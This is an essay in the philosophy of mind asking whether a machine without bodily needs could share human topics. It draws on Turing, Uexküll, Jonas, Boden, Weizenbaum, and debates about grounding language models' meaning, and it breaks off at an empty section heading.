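# Could a Machine Mind Without Bodily Needs Share Human Topics?

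## Turing's bodiless machine and what it means to share a topic

Whether a machine without bodily needs could share human topics is a question in the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of human conversation concerns food, health, money, family and other matters that bear on staying alive. A machine that stands in one place and needs only electricity has none of this to deal with, so one might expect it to have narrow experience and little to discuss with a person. Some people reply that present AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, which describes human life in detail. Others think that a mind can take an interest in things for reasons unrelated to survival.

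Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 work helped found the theory of computing, encountered the problem in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote it for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), where he had designed an early electronic computer. NPL dates the report to shortly before he left for Manchester. It was not printed until 1968. B. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings in *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls it in effect the first manifesto of AI.

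In the report Turing considered the most direct way to build a thinking machine, which is to replace every part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, at some danger to the public. Even then, Turing wrote, it would have no contact with "food, sex, sport" and many other things that interest human beings. He thought the method was probably sure to work, but far too slow to be practical.

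Turing proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do with almost no body, having at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. He listed five branches of thought that might suit it: games such as chess and poker, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He favoured games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics, because they need little contact with the outside world. A chess machine, for example, only has to tell one position on the board from another and announce its moves. Turing thought learning languages would be the most impressive of the five, since it is the most human, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

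### How machines learned language anyway

Turing's doubt was reasonable in 1948. Children learn the word "cup" while holding cups, and nobody had shown another way to learn it. Prediction turned out to be another way. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces the idea to the year of Turing's report, when the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a theory of communication that used the statistics of character and word sequences in English. Shannon took his samples from random pages of books instead of running the method on a computer. To repeat the exercise by hand, a reader can start with the word "hungry", open a book at random, read until "hungry" appears, write down the word after it, and then do the same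 with that word.

A modern model takes far more of the preceding text into account. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each position the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its error is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. In the sentence "She had eaten nothing since Tuesday and was very hungry", a network that puts most of its probability on "hungry" for the last word has a much smaller error there than one that has learned nothing about people and spreads its probability over thousands of continuations. Afterwards, developers usually train the model further to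 act as an assistant, first on examples of good answers and then with a reward signal that makes well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Many models now also take in images and sound, which software converts into a form the network can process alongside text. Many can also use tools. The model writes a search query or code, other software runs it, and the result comes back as further input.

Turing's 1950 paper describes a simple learning machine in which a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to happen again. He remarked that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Likewise, the fact that a language model has learned through rewards does not settle whether it wants anything.

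The doubt about feasibility has not held up, at least if learning a language means becoming fluent in it. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes present models as learning from experience without special tricks and as able to appear human to ordinary people in conversation. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who is skeptical of the claims people make about these systems, grants that ChatGPT seems to have the sort of language expertise people once imagined an intelligent machine would have. He cites an experiment from October 2023 in which the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 41% of games, compared with 63% for human participants and 27% for ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s. The researchers, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, ran a different version in 2025, in which interrogators talked to a person and a machine at once. A later model, instructed to play a human character,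 passed 73% of the time.

How much weight such figures deserve is debatable. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that Turing meant his test mainly as a thought experiment. He cites Turing's 1951 warning that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended result would be a "gross form of cheating", and concludes that nobody has ever run a proper Turing test. Instructing a model to play a character looks like the kind of cheating Turing warned against. This objection concerns what the test measures, however, and has little bearing on whether the model can use English. A more serious reservation is that sense organs and locomotion did play a part in the model's learning, because the people who wrote the text it learned from had them.

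### Strawberries and Helen Keller

By 1950 Turing had moved from chess to conversation. Gonçalves traces the change to two critics at Manchester. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, dismissed chess as evidence of intelligence because its rules can be written down in full. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, held that speech sets human intelligence apart. In a June 1949 lecture, he said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing told *The Times* that the comparison was a little unfair, since "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine".

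It was a joke, but it bears on what a machine and a person could talk about. In the same lecture, Jefferson imagined a mechanical tortoise that shied away from bright light, cold and loud noise. It might fool a credulous onlooker, he said, but another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion". Turing and Jefferson disagreed about nearly everything else to do with machine minds, but both seem to have assumed that companionship comes more easily between creatures of the same kind.

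The assumption comes up again in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing went through a list of things that people said a machine could never do, and one of them was to enjoy strawberries and cream. He allowed that this might strike the reader as frivolous. One could perhaps build a machine that enjoyed the dish, he wrote, but it would be idiotic to try. What he took seriously was a further effect: the inability contributes to other disabilities, such as the difficulty of the same kind of friendliness arising between man and machine as between one man and another. (His own comparison was with two white men or two black men, so he was thinking of friendliness that rests on likeness.)

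The test cannot detect a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries, because the machine can type that it likes them. Turing still conceded that this inability would affect how people and machines got on, though he did not say how. Presumably, people become friendly partly by enjoying the same things and talking about them, and someone who learns that a machine has never tasted anything will interpret its remarks about strawberries differently.

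Later in the paper, Turing suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and teaching it. He admitted that it would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, so it could not be sent out to fill the coal scuttle. This did not worry him much, because he thought Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He closed by suggesting two ways to begin, both of which he thought worth trying. One was to teach the machine an abstract activity such as chess, and the other was to give it the best sense organs that money could buy and then teach it English.

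Keller's education, which she described in her own books, is good evidence that a mind can lose sight and hearing and still learn a language. It doesn't show whether a mind that never had bodily needs could do the same, because Keller could still touch, taste, smell and walk about, and she got hungry and cold like anyone else.

### No need, and no embedding

These passages involve two separate things a system can lack, needs and embedding. A need is something a system must keep obtaining or it will cease to exist or function, as an animal must keep obtaining food. A system is embedded when it is in surroundings that it senses, acts on and is affected by. Turing's roaming robot is embedded but still has no contact with food. A patient in a coma needs food but is hardly embedded at all. A language model running in a data centre needs electricity, but people maintain the supply, and nothing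 the model does in an ordinary conversation determines whether the power stays on.

Being embedded in an environment and having needs are separate properties, and an engineer would give them to a machine by different means. They are easy to confuse because animals have both, and sense their surroundings largely to find what they need. Cameras and wheels embed a machine in its environment but give it nothing to look for. A battery that the machine has to keep charged gives it a need, though it may learn about little besides charging points. Anyone who says that a machine would have nothing to talk about should therefore specify whether the cause is a lack of embedding or a lack of needs.

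Embedding is also a matter of degree, and it does not require a body with limbs. In a passage that *Incomputability after Alan Turing* (2013) reproduces, Brooks rates Turing's 1948 report above the 1950 paper, partly because the report distinguished embodied from disembodied intelligence. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that the usual distinction between the two is misplaced. It holds that a robot differs from other AI systems only in which parts of the world it can observe and alter, and that a language model has a linguistic counterpart to embodiment if it directly helps settle how people use words. A model that only reproduces existing usage would not qualify, but one whose phrases pass into the speech of the people who talk to it might. Even if this argument is right, a model could be embedded in this way without having any needs.

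### Competence, acquaintance and concern

"Sharing a topic" is just as loose and can mean at least three things. Hunger can illustrate each.

Competence is the ability to talk about a topic correctly and informatively. A speaker who is competent about hunger can explain why the stomach growls, how several days without food affect a person's temper, and why someone who has starved should not eat a large meal straight away. An examiner can check this by asking questions, as in the oral examination that Turing thought would reveal whether a candidate understood a subject or had learned it "parrot fashion".

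Acquaintance with a topic means having had the experience it concerns. For hunger, that means having been hungry. A transcript is poor evidence of that history. A language model can produce the sentence "I'm starving" because people often write it.

Concern means caring how the matter under discussion turns out. A mother has concern when she asks whether the shop is still open because her children have had no supper. So does an official who has never missed a meal but lies awake over a failed harvest. Jefferson's list of what no mechanism could feel, which Turing quoted in full, ends with being "angry or depressed when it cannot get what it wants". This last item requires concern, whereas the strawberries example is about acquaintance.

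These are grades of sharing in the sense that a conversation is fuller when both parties have all of them, but a higher grade does not require the lower ones. A newborn baby is acquainted with hunger but has no competence. The official has competence and concern but almost no acquaintance. A man who went hungry in his youth but now skips reports of famine has acquaintance without concern.

The claim that a machine would have little to discuss with people is stronger or weaker depending on whether it concerns competence, acquaintance or concern. It is already false of language models' competence, since they can talk about hunger at length and mostly correctly. It seems right about their acquaintance with hunger, because nothing in their training puts them in the condition of a body short of food. Concern is harder to judge, because one would have to decide what counts as caring, and whether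 a system can care about an outcome that makes no difference to its own survival. Turing's remark about friendliness also raises the question of how much a conversation loses when only one side has acquaintance or concern.

The word "interest" also has two senses. An interest can be something that draws a mind's attention and makes it want to know or talk about it. Turing meant this sense when he called food and sport things of interest to human beings. A being's interests can also be what is good for it, called welfare here. Eating is good for a hungry man even if he doesn't find food an interesting subject, and a historian may be fascinated by a fourteenth-century famine that can no longer do her any good or harm. So even if nothing is good or bad for a machine, it doesn't follow that nothing could hold its attention. That conclusion also requires the premise that attention always serves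 welfare in the end, which people dispute.

Nobody has settled whether any existing AI system is conscious, that is, whether it has experiences at all, and the argument so far doesn't depend on the answer. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness but did not think one had to solve it before answering his own question. He could set it aside because his test measures competence. Acquaintance, however, requires experience, so the claim that a stationary machine would have a narrow range of experiences applies only if the machine has experiences at all.

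Even in that form, the claim assumes that narrow surroundings lead to narrow experience, and that assumption needs defending. Someone who spends an afternoon in an armchair reading a novel about a famine has very limited surroundings, but we do not usually conclude that their experience that afternoon was just as limited. The same might be true of a machine that takes in millions of pages of text. The usual reply is that the reader had eaten, gone hungry and been afraid before opening the book, and the machine had not.

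## The view that interests come from the need to survive

Anyone who says that a reader can follow a famine novel because she has been hungry herself relies on a theory about where interest comes from. According to this theory, people find things interesting because they are living creatures that have to keep themselves alive. A machine that does not have to do so would have no reason to find anything interesting. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each defended parts of the theory. None of them sets out the whole argument in this form, but their claims fit together as follows:

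1. A living thing has to keep maintaining itself, or it dies.
2. Some things are therefore good for it and others are bad for it.
3. It therefore attends to those things, since creatures that ignored them died out.
4. Interests grow out of this attention.
5. A machine that does nothing to maintain itself has no such starting point.
6. Its interests, if it has any, are therefore few, or alien to ours.

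Few people dispute that living things attend to what helps or harms them. But people disagree about whether interests can also arise in other ways and, if they cannot, how much a machine without bodily needs would lack.

### From metabolism to attention

The best-known illustration is a tick, which the Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll described in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934). The female tick has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig, where she waits. Butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. The mammal's colour, the noise it makes and the rest of the forest play no part in her life. Uexküll called the part of the world that a creature picks out in this way its environment (*Umwelt* in German). What is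 biologically significant to the creature determines which part that is. He also reported that ticks in Rostock had survived for eighteen years without a meal, during which their environment presumably contained very little.

Uexküll did not measure the size of a creature's world by counting its needs, so his account does not imply that a stationary machine that needs only electricity would have a world containing only a voltage. In the same passage he compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, and raisins are not necessary for survival. Ticks and people both need food, water and a tolerable temperature, yet people notice far more. Uexküll also thought that an animal contains a subject who perceives and acts, and he told readers who regarded living things as mere machines to give up hope of glimpsing these worlds. For that reason, he would probably have denied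 a machine any environment at all, however many needs it had.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, tried to explain why anything matters to a creature. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he began with metabolism, the chemical process by which an organism takes in matter, uses it and gets rid of the waste. A stone lasts until something breaks it, but an organism dies if it stops replacing the matter it consists of. It always needs new matter, though no particular portion of it. Jonas thought that such a being has a stake in what happens to it. He called its constant striving to preserve itself "self-concern", according to EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*, a summary of a later collection of his essays.

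The idea goes back at least to the Second World War, when Jonas argued in letters to his wife (*Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*) that a living thing, when touched, feels itself as well as what is touching it. Later he used the difference between plants and animals to explain desire. A plant's roots touch what it needs, but an animal's food is usually somewhere else, so the animal has to perceive it from a distance and keep wanting it until it gets there. For Jonas, perception, movement and desire all help animals cross this distance, and human thought is a further development of them.

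The biology here is uncontroversial, but the claim that such a being has something at stake needs more support. A flame also replaces its matter constantly and goes out when the supply stops, yet nobody thinks a flame has anything at stake. Francis Heylighen, who works on complex systems in Brussels, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that organisms differ because they have evolved a drive of their own, whereas outside forces keep flames, rivers and hurricanes going. For example, a thirsty animal travels a long way to find a water hole, while a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself.

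Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and traces them to mechanisms that the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. These selectors steer an animal away from harmful behaviour that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that could have poisoned it. Bacteria have very simple selectors. If a moving bacterium senses that the food concentration is falling, it changes direction until it is heading towards the food again. More complex animals can avoid a thorn bush because they anticipate the pain, and people can compare imagined futures and choose one as a goal. Heylighen lists the brain's chemical signalling systems that affect fear, attachment and curiosity among the mechanisms that evolution has added.

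This is the most detailed account of how need could lead to attention, but two of its examples raise problems for the next step, from attention to interest. A bacterium maintains itself and responds to things that are good for it, yet hardly anyone would say that it takes an interest in sugar. Interest must require something more than need, and the likely candidates, such as memory and the ability to compare imagined outcomes, are abilities that a machine might also have. The berry shows that a selector responds to a sign of what is good or bad for the animal, and a sign can be present without what it stands for, as in Heylighen's example of a sweet fruit that is poisonous. The tick, according to Uexküll, has no sense of taste and will drink any liquid at the right temperature. If attention attaches to signs, it can be directed at things that have little to do with the need that produced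 it.

Mark Solms, a South African neuroscientist, adds feelings to the account. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021) he treats hunger, fear and desire as measures of need. Peter Watts, a science fiction writer, summarizes the argument sympathetically in *The Aspirational Zombie* (2022). An animal has several needs at a time and cannot attend to all of them. It cannot eat and sleep at once, for example, so its brain weighs the needs against each other, and the result is a feeling. A hungry animal that notices a lion stops feeling hungry and feels afraid, though its stomach is still empty. On this view, a creature has needs only if it is set on staying alive. Solms therefore holds that consciousness requires feelings, which in turn require a drive to survive.

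The lion example helps show how needs could direct attention from moment to moment. But if the brain can do all the complicated weighing without awareness, Watts asks, why should it need awareness for the last and simplest step of identifying the top priority? Unless Solms has an answer, a system could rank its needs without feeling anything.

The philosopher Alva Noë starts from disturbance rather than the threat of death. In *Rage against the machine*, he calls the human animal "a creature of disturbance", as if it always had a pebble in its shoe. He quotes Jonas's remark that irritability is the germ of having a world, and argues that without disturbance there would be no language, games or care. His version covers far more than survival, and most of his examples come from culture. To learn the piano, a person has to force hands and posture into the positions the keyboard requires. Nobody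 manages this completely, and Noë thinks musicians make their art out of the struggle. Speakers constantly misunderstand each other and ask what the other person meant, and they change the language by doing so.

Noë can explain an interest in music more easily than someone who starts from food and danger, but he has more difficulty explaining why machines would not have interests. A language model writing a computer program often runs into errors and has to try again, which looks like a disturbance. Noë would presumably say that the errors do not bother the model. The natural reason to give is Jonas's, that the model has nothing to lose.

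### Computers that "don't give a damn"

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." The line comes from a paper about understanding ordinary language, though people often repeat it as a remark about motivation. Haugeland argued that to follow a story, a reader has to grasp what is at stake for its characters, for instance when they feel guilty or embarrassed. He thought only someone who cares what sort of person they are can do this.

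Heylighen gives the fullest explanation of why present systems do not care. A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat, much as an organism takes in food and gives off waste, but this flow does not affect what the AI decides. If the power failed, he writes, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore the power. He calls such a system allopoietic, from the Greek for making something other than itself, because it makes answers, whereas an organism makes more of its own parts. Its goals also come from the people who prompt it. He admits that a kind of selection has shaped AI systems too, since developers keep what users find useful, but he thinks this favours eagerness to please over any drive to survive.

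Inman Harvey (2024) takes a similar view of existing machines. He argues that engineers, with few exceptions, have set out to make tools for people to use, and that tools have no motivations of their own. His argument concerns what engineers have wanted to build, so it leaves open what they could build if they had other aims.

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, made the argument from needs most directly, first at Cambridge in June 2018 and then in an essay adapted for the online magazine *Aeon*. In the abstract of *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, she argued that people care about things because they have needs, and that they accept goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, she reasoned, so they have no real goals either. *Robot says* begins with John Marcher, the central character of Henry James's *The Beast in the Jungle*, who is convinced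 that something sets him apart from everyone else. He learns at the end of the story that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden remarks that this distinguishes Marcher from other people but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

Boden took her list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who distinguished five levels in 1943. From lowest to highest, they are biological needs such as food, warmth and sleep; safety; love and belonging; esteem; and self-actualisation, which includes personal growth. Goals are much more varied than needs. Boden wrote that a man who queues for a loaf of rye bread may be hungry, but he may also want to paint it, use it in a religious ritual or test it for ergot poisoning. People take many of their goals from the culture around them. In her view, all goals ultimately rest on needs, which is why people care whether they succeed. Garry Kasparov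 was devastated when IBM's Deep Blue beat him at chess in 1997, whereas DeepMind's program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

She also applied the argument to conversation and company. Research had found that lonely residents were much less distressed if they had just one hour a week of personal interaction suited to them. Boden thought such interaction required a caring person, who finds out what interests a patient and then shares in it, and that a computer could not do this. She cited Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA. He had insisted in 1976 that it was "simply obscene" to let a computer take over a task that involves respect, understanding and love between people.

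In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum was willing to call a robot a kind of organism if it could learn from experience and gave priority to protecting its own parts, and he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent it might become. But he held that an organism's intelligence depends on the problems it has to deal with, and that no machine faces human problems in human terms. A human infant, for example, depends completely on someone who feeds and holds it, and this early dependence affects the adult it becomes. A robot that protects its own circuits faces different problems. Weizenbaum concluded that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to genuine human concerns.

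Boden thought that nothing matters to a machine, whereas Weizenbaum allowed that things might matter to it, though not the things that matter to us. If Boden was right, a machine could answer questions about people's concerns but would have none of its own to bring up. The machine Weizenbaum allowed for might have many, but people might find them dull or incomprehensible. Weizenbaum's view is harder to refute by building a better machine, because even a robot with pressing needs would have different needs from ours. But people with very different problems do manage to talk, as when a fisherman explains his worries to an accountant. Weizenbaum could reply that both of them were once infants and that both will die, but then he would have to say how much common ground a conversation requires.

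### Does Boden show that machines could not have motives?

Critics of Boden's essay often complain that she does not show why machines could not have motives. She wrote that it makes no sense even to imagine future AI systems with needs, because only things that exist autonomously, meaning living organisms, have needs. In the blog post *Three rules for any article on AI*, Taylor (2018) asks what justifies this claim. Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems with goals would tend to protect themselves, and Boden accused him of assuming without proof that such systems can care about anything. Taylor answers that she assumes the opposite, also without proof. He thinks an AI system does have needs like those on Maslow's two lowest levels, though it may not want what it needs.

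If a need is something a system must keep obtaining in order to function, Taylor is right, since a data centre needs electricity and a car needs petrol. But nobody thinks a car cares about petrol, so needs alone do not produce caring, and Boden's argument requires a further condition. Jonas and Heylighen suggest that the condition is self-maintenance. An organism's own activity keeps it in existence, whereas a car's activity carries people about and its owner has to fill the tank. This improves on the claim that only living things have needs, because it identifies which feature of life is supposed to matter. It also weakens Boden's conclusion, because whether a machine could maintain itself is a question for engineers, some of whom are trying to build machines with needs.

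Someone might object that people are moved by how hunger feels, not by self-maintenance. But the feeling can move a person to eat only if it has effects. It would then be part of the natural order of causes, and it is not obvious why a machine could not have something similar. Boden did not discuss this, although it matters to her argument because she also described a computer's goals as "empty of feeling". The criticism here is of her claim that no machine could ever be different, and her description of the systems of 2018 may still have been correct.

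### Number theory and chess

Turing picked chess and mathematics for his bodiless "brain". People have pursued both for centuries, though only a few professionals make a living from them. Greek mathematicians studied prime numbers more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages. Interest in these subjects is hard to explain by the need to survive, and they are also subjects in which a machine without a body would be at the smallest disadvantage.

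The usual answer is that interests like chess and number theory are driven by older ones. Chess is a contest, and people like to win contests. Heylighen compares human competition for status to the pecking orders of social animals, in which the strongest gets first access to scarce food. Noë mentions children who become so anxious playing competitive chess that they feel sick, and he doubts that anyone would recognise a game as human if this could never happen. An interest in number theory might draw on curiosity. An animal that explores its surroundings when it is not thirsty will know where to find water in a drought, so natural selection may have favoured animals that explore for no immediate reason.

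This view is plausible as an account of how interests began. But a drive's origin does not determine what it can later attach to, or whether it still depends on its original purpose. People who use contraception enjoy sex while preventing the result that presumably explains why they enjoy it. The American psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that adult motives often become independent of the needs they grew out of, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples was a former sailor who may have first gone to sea to earn a living but still longs for it when he no longer needs the income.

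Even if every interest anyone has ever had goes back to some need, it does not follow that interests can arise in no other way. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without the feathers that birds use. To rule out a machine with interests, a defender of this view has to show that need is the only possible source of interests. Observation cannot show this at present, because all the creatures that we confidently credit with interests are animals, and all animals have needs.

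A defender could reply that the old needs still sustain the interest. If a mathematician stopped caring what other people thought and no longer wanted to belong, perhaps she would lose her interest in primes too. This claim is stronger, but Maslow's list makes it very difficult to test. In 1832 Évariste Galois wrote a long letter about his mathematical results on the eve of the duel that killed him. The letter did nothing for his survival, but one could say that he needed recognition, which belongs to esteem, or needed to complete his work, which belongs to self-actualisation. Because the list includes personal growth, it is hard to think of any interest that would not serve one of the needs on it.

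Boden's own argument faces a further difficulty, because she granted that a person can survive, though unhappily, if only the two lowest levels of need are met. Esteem and self-actualisation are therefore needs only in a looser sense, as when someone says that a talented child needs a challenge. If an interest in number theory rests on needs of this kind, it does not rest on survival. Boden could still insist that the higher levels depend on the lower ones, so that a being with no body to feed could never come to want esteem. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute, and the order of Maslow's list does not prove it.

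### Lack of concern or lack of competence?

If every step of the argument is sound, though, the machine cares about nothing, including whether the shop is still open or whether the harvest fails. On Solms's version, it also has no firsthand knowledge of hunger, fear or any other feeling, because feelings require a drive to survive. Neither conclusion implies that the machine would talk badly about food or farming. That would require the further premise that nobody can talk competently about a subject without caring about it.

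Haugeland argued, roughly, that following a story takes a reader who cares, so a computer that "doesn't give a damn" should fail to follow stories. This was reasonable to expect in 1979, because programs of the time got lost in very simple stories. Language models now summarise novels and explain why a character is embarrassed. A defender of Haugeland can say that this is not real understanding, but then asking questions about a story could no longer test whether a reader understands it.

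Others who trace caring to needs make weaker claims. Boden gives AlphaGo as an example of a program that is extremely good at a game whose outcome does not matter to it. Heylighen grants that users can have long and deep conversations with a language model about practically any topic. He also thinks that models absorb human values from their training text, though he calls these acquired preferences and denies that anything is good or bad for the model itself.

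Noë comes closest to claiming a lack of ability as well. He writes that computers play our games but have no concerns of their own and "make no new games". Taken literally, the last claim is false. In 2007 Ludi, a program by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, generated the rules of a board game that a small publisher later sold as Yavalath. Noë could answer that Browne wanted a new game and chose how the program would judge its candidates. That seems fair, but it means the program could produce a playable game without having a reason to want one.

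The argument from survival therefore better explains why a machine might not care about human topics than why it would be ignorant of them. If Heylighen is right that a model's goals all come from its users, we should expect a model that nobody has given a topic to have nothing it wants to bring up. Anyone who thinks that a machine also fails to understand what hunger is needs a different premise, most obviously that words get their meaning from a body that senses and acts in the world.

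## The view that understanding needs a body in a world

Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would look up one unfamiliar word and find only other unfamiliar words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example to introduce the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a machine could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Harnad answered that some symbols have to connect to the senses. A child who has seen and held cups knows what "cup" means, and can then learn other words from explanations that use it.

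If Harnad was right, a machine that isn't embedded in the world doesn't grasp what words are about, so it should lack competence with human topics as well as concern for them. The argument doesn't directly involve bodily needs. A robot with cameras and hands but no hunger might understand "cup" perfectly well, whereas a hungry creature that had never sensed anything would not.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

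The best-known argument of this kind about language models is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They treat this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which the expression *e* can evoke the intent *i*. Formally, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of things speakers intend to communicate. Understanding someone means working out *i* from *e*. For example, a person who hears "Open the window!" has to work out that the speaker wants a real window opened. A system that learns from form alone gets only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation.

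Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are and cannot help. The bear eats A, but Bender and Koller write that she would otherwise have noticed the deception.

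They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models do far better. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Models can also give A sensible advice about bears.

The octopus overheard only the small talk of two people, whereas a model's training text includes advice from people who have met bears. B is on another island and can see neither the bear nor the sticks, so his only advantage over the octopus is having handled sticks before. Whether text can substitute for that experience depends on how much people have written down of what they learn by handling things.

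Bender and Koller meant their conclusion to hold for any amount of text. They also imagined a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They admitted that such code contains unit tests, which specify the result a program should give for a particular input, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests could learn something about what programs do. They counted the tests as partial grounding, in addition to form. But ordinary English contains something similar, such as novels in which one person asks for a window to be opened and another person opens it. If unit tests count as partial grounding, it is hard to see why a story that reports a request and its result should not. And if such stories do count, no large collection of human writing is form alone.

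Bender and Koller also argue that the meaning A finds in the octopus's replies comes entirely from her own interpretation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call a similar tendency linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People perceive a mind behind text that resembles human conversation, even when the text is not enough evidence of one. This could explain why A takes "Cool idea, great job!" as a compliment. It explains much less well a reply with instructions for a catapult that A did not already know and that work when she follows them, because her interpretation alone could not make the catapult work.

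The octopus has a reason to start talking, which a language model seems to lack. Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that the octopus is an organism with motivation. It cuts the cable because it is lonely, and if A ever worked out who was writing to her, it could presumably tell her a good deal about the sea floor. A present-day model could give better advice about the bear, but nothing in its situation corresponds to the octopus's loneliness.

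### Can training connect words to things?

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask Harnad's question about neural networks, which work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. Their "vector grounding problem" is how these numbers could be about dogs or Paris without a person interpreting them that way. They find that researchers use "grounding" for five things. A network's representation of the word "dog" might connect to actual dogs, to images of dogs, to other words such as "pet" and "furry", to what another speaker means by "dog", or to a database of facts about dogs. They argue that only the connection to actual dogs solves the problem, because each of the others merely connects one representation to another. This counts against Harnad's own solution, because something has to make an image inside a machine an image of a dog, just as something has to make the word refer to dogs.

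To explain what that something is, they use a theory of how brain states come to represent things. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, so their activity carries information about edges. Other parts of the brain use that information, and natural selection favoured the cells because they carried it. Detecting edges is therefore their function, just as pumping blood is the heart's. Having a function also makes error possible, because a cell that fires when there is no edge, as in some optical illusions, fails to perform that function.

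A language model gets its information about dogs through people who have seen dogs and written about them. But most people also learned about enriched uranium at second hand, and nobody doubts that they can talk about it. It is harder to show that anything in a model has the function of tracking the world, because a model first learns only to predict text. The main argument that something does is based on a later stage of training, which rewards the answers that human judges prefer. When the judges prefer true answers, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right, much as natural selection favoured the edge-detecting cells.

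Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without being told the rules or shown a board. Researchers found patterns inside the network that encoded whether a square was empty, held a disc belonging to the player whose turn it was, or held an opponent's disc. When they altered a pattern so that it encoded a disc as the other player's, the predicted moves changed to match. Board games have strict rules, however, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same to happen in ordinary language only in limited areas.

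The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that models are already impressive before anyone tunes them to human preferences. He found it odd that such a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether their outputs mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the quality of an output is a separate question from whether it has meaning. A simple animal can have internal states that represent things, while a complex system might produce impressive text without such states.

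*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also raises the possibility that models could be just as successful without this connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they separate whether a model's output has meaning from how good it is, and they do not claim that models understand anything. The possibility is harder to accept for someone who expects a machine without a body to be incompetent. If a model could talk about catapults equally well with or without grounding, a lack of grounding would be no reason to expect it to talk about them badly.

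Grindrod proposed a different solution, which does not depend on what happens inside a model. He applied the work of Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher who explains the meanings of words by their function, much as biologists explain hearts. People keep copying a word because earlier uses of it did something useful for both speakers and hearers. "Bear" has survived in English because it has so often got people to think about bears, and each new use is a copy of earlier ones. A language model picks up the word from those earlier uses, so its own uses belong to the same line of copies and have the same meaning. Grindrod concluded that a model's sentences can be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts. That seems right, but it does not show that the model understands them, because a sign that reads "Beware of bears" is also meaningful without understanding anything.

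Both proposals make a body less important than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In SayCan, for example, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's words are no better grounded than before. RT-2's developers, by contrast, trained the model further on robot control, which could improve its grounding. If this is correct, giving a stationary machine wheels and a camera could help ground its words only if the machine also learned from what it encountered.

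### Davidson's triangle

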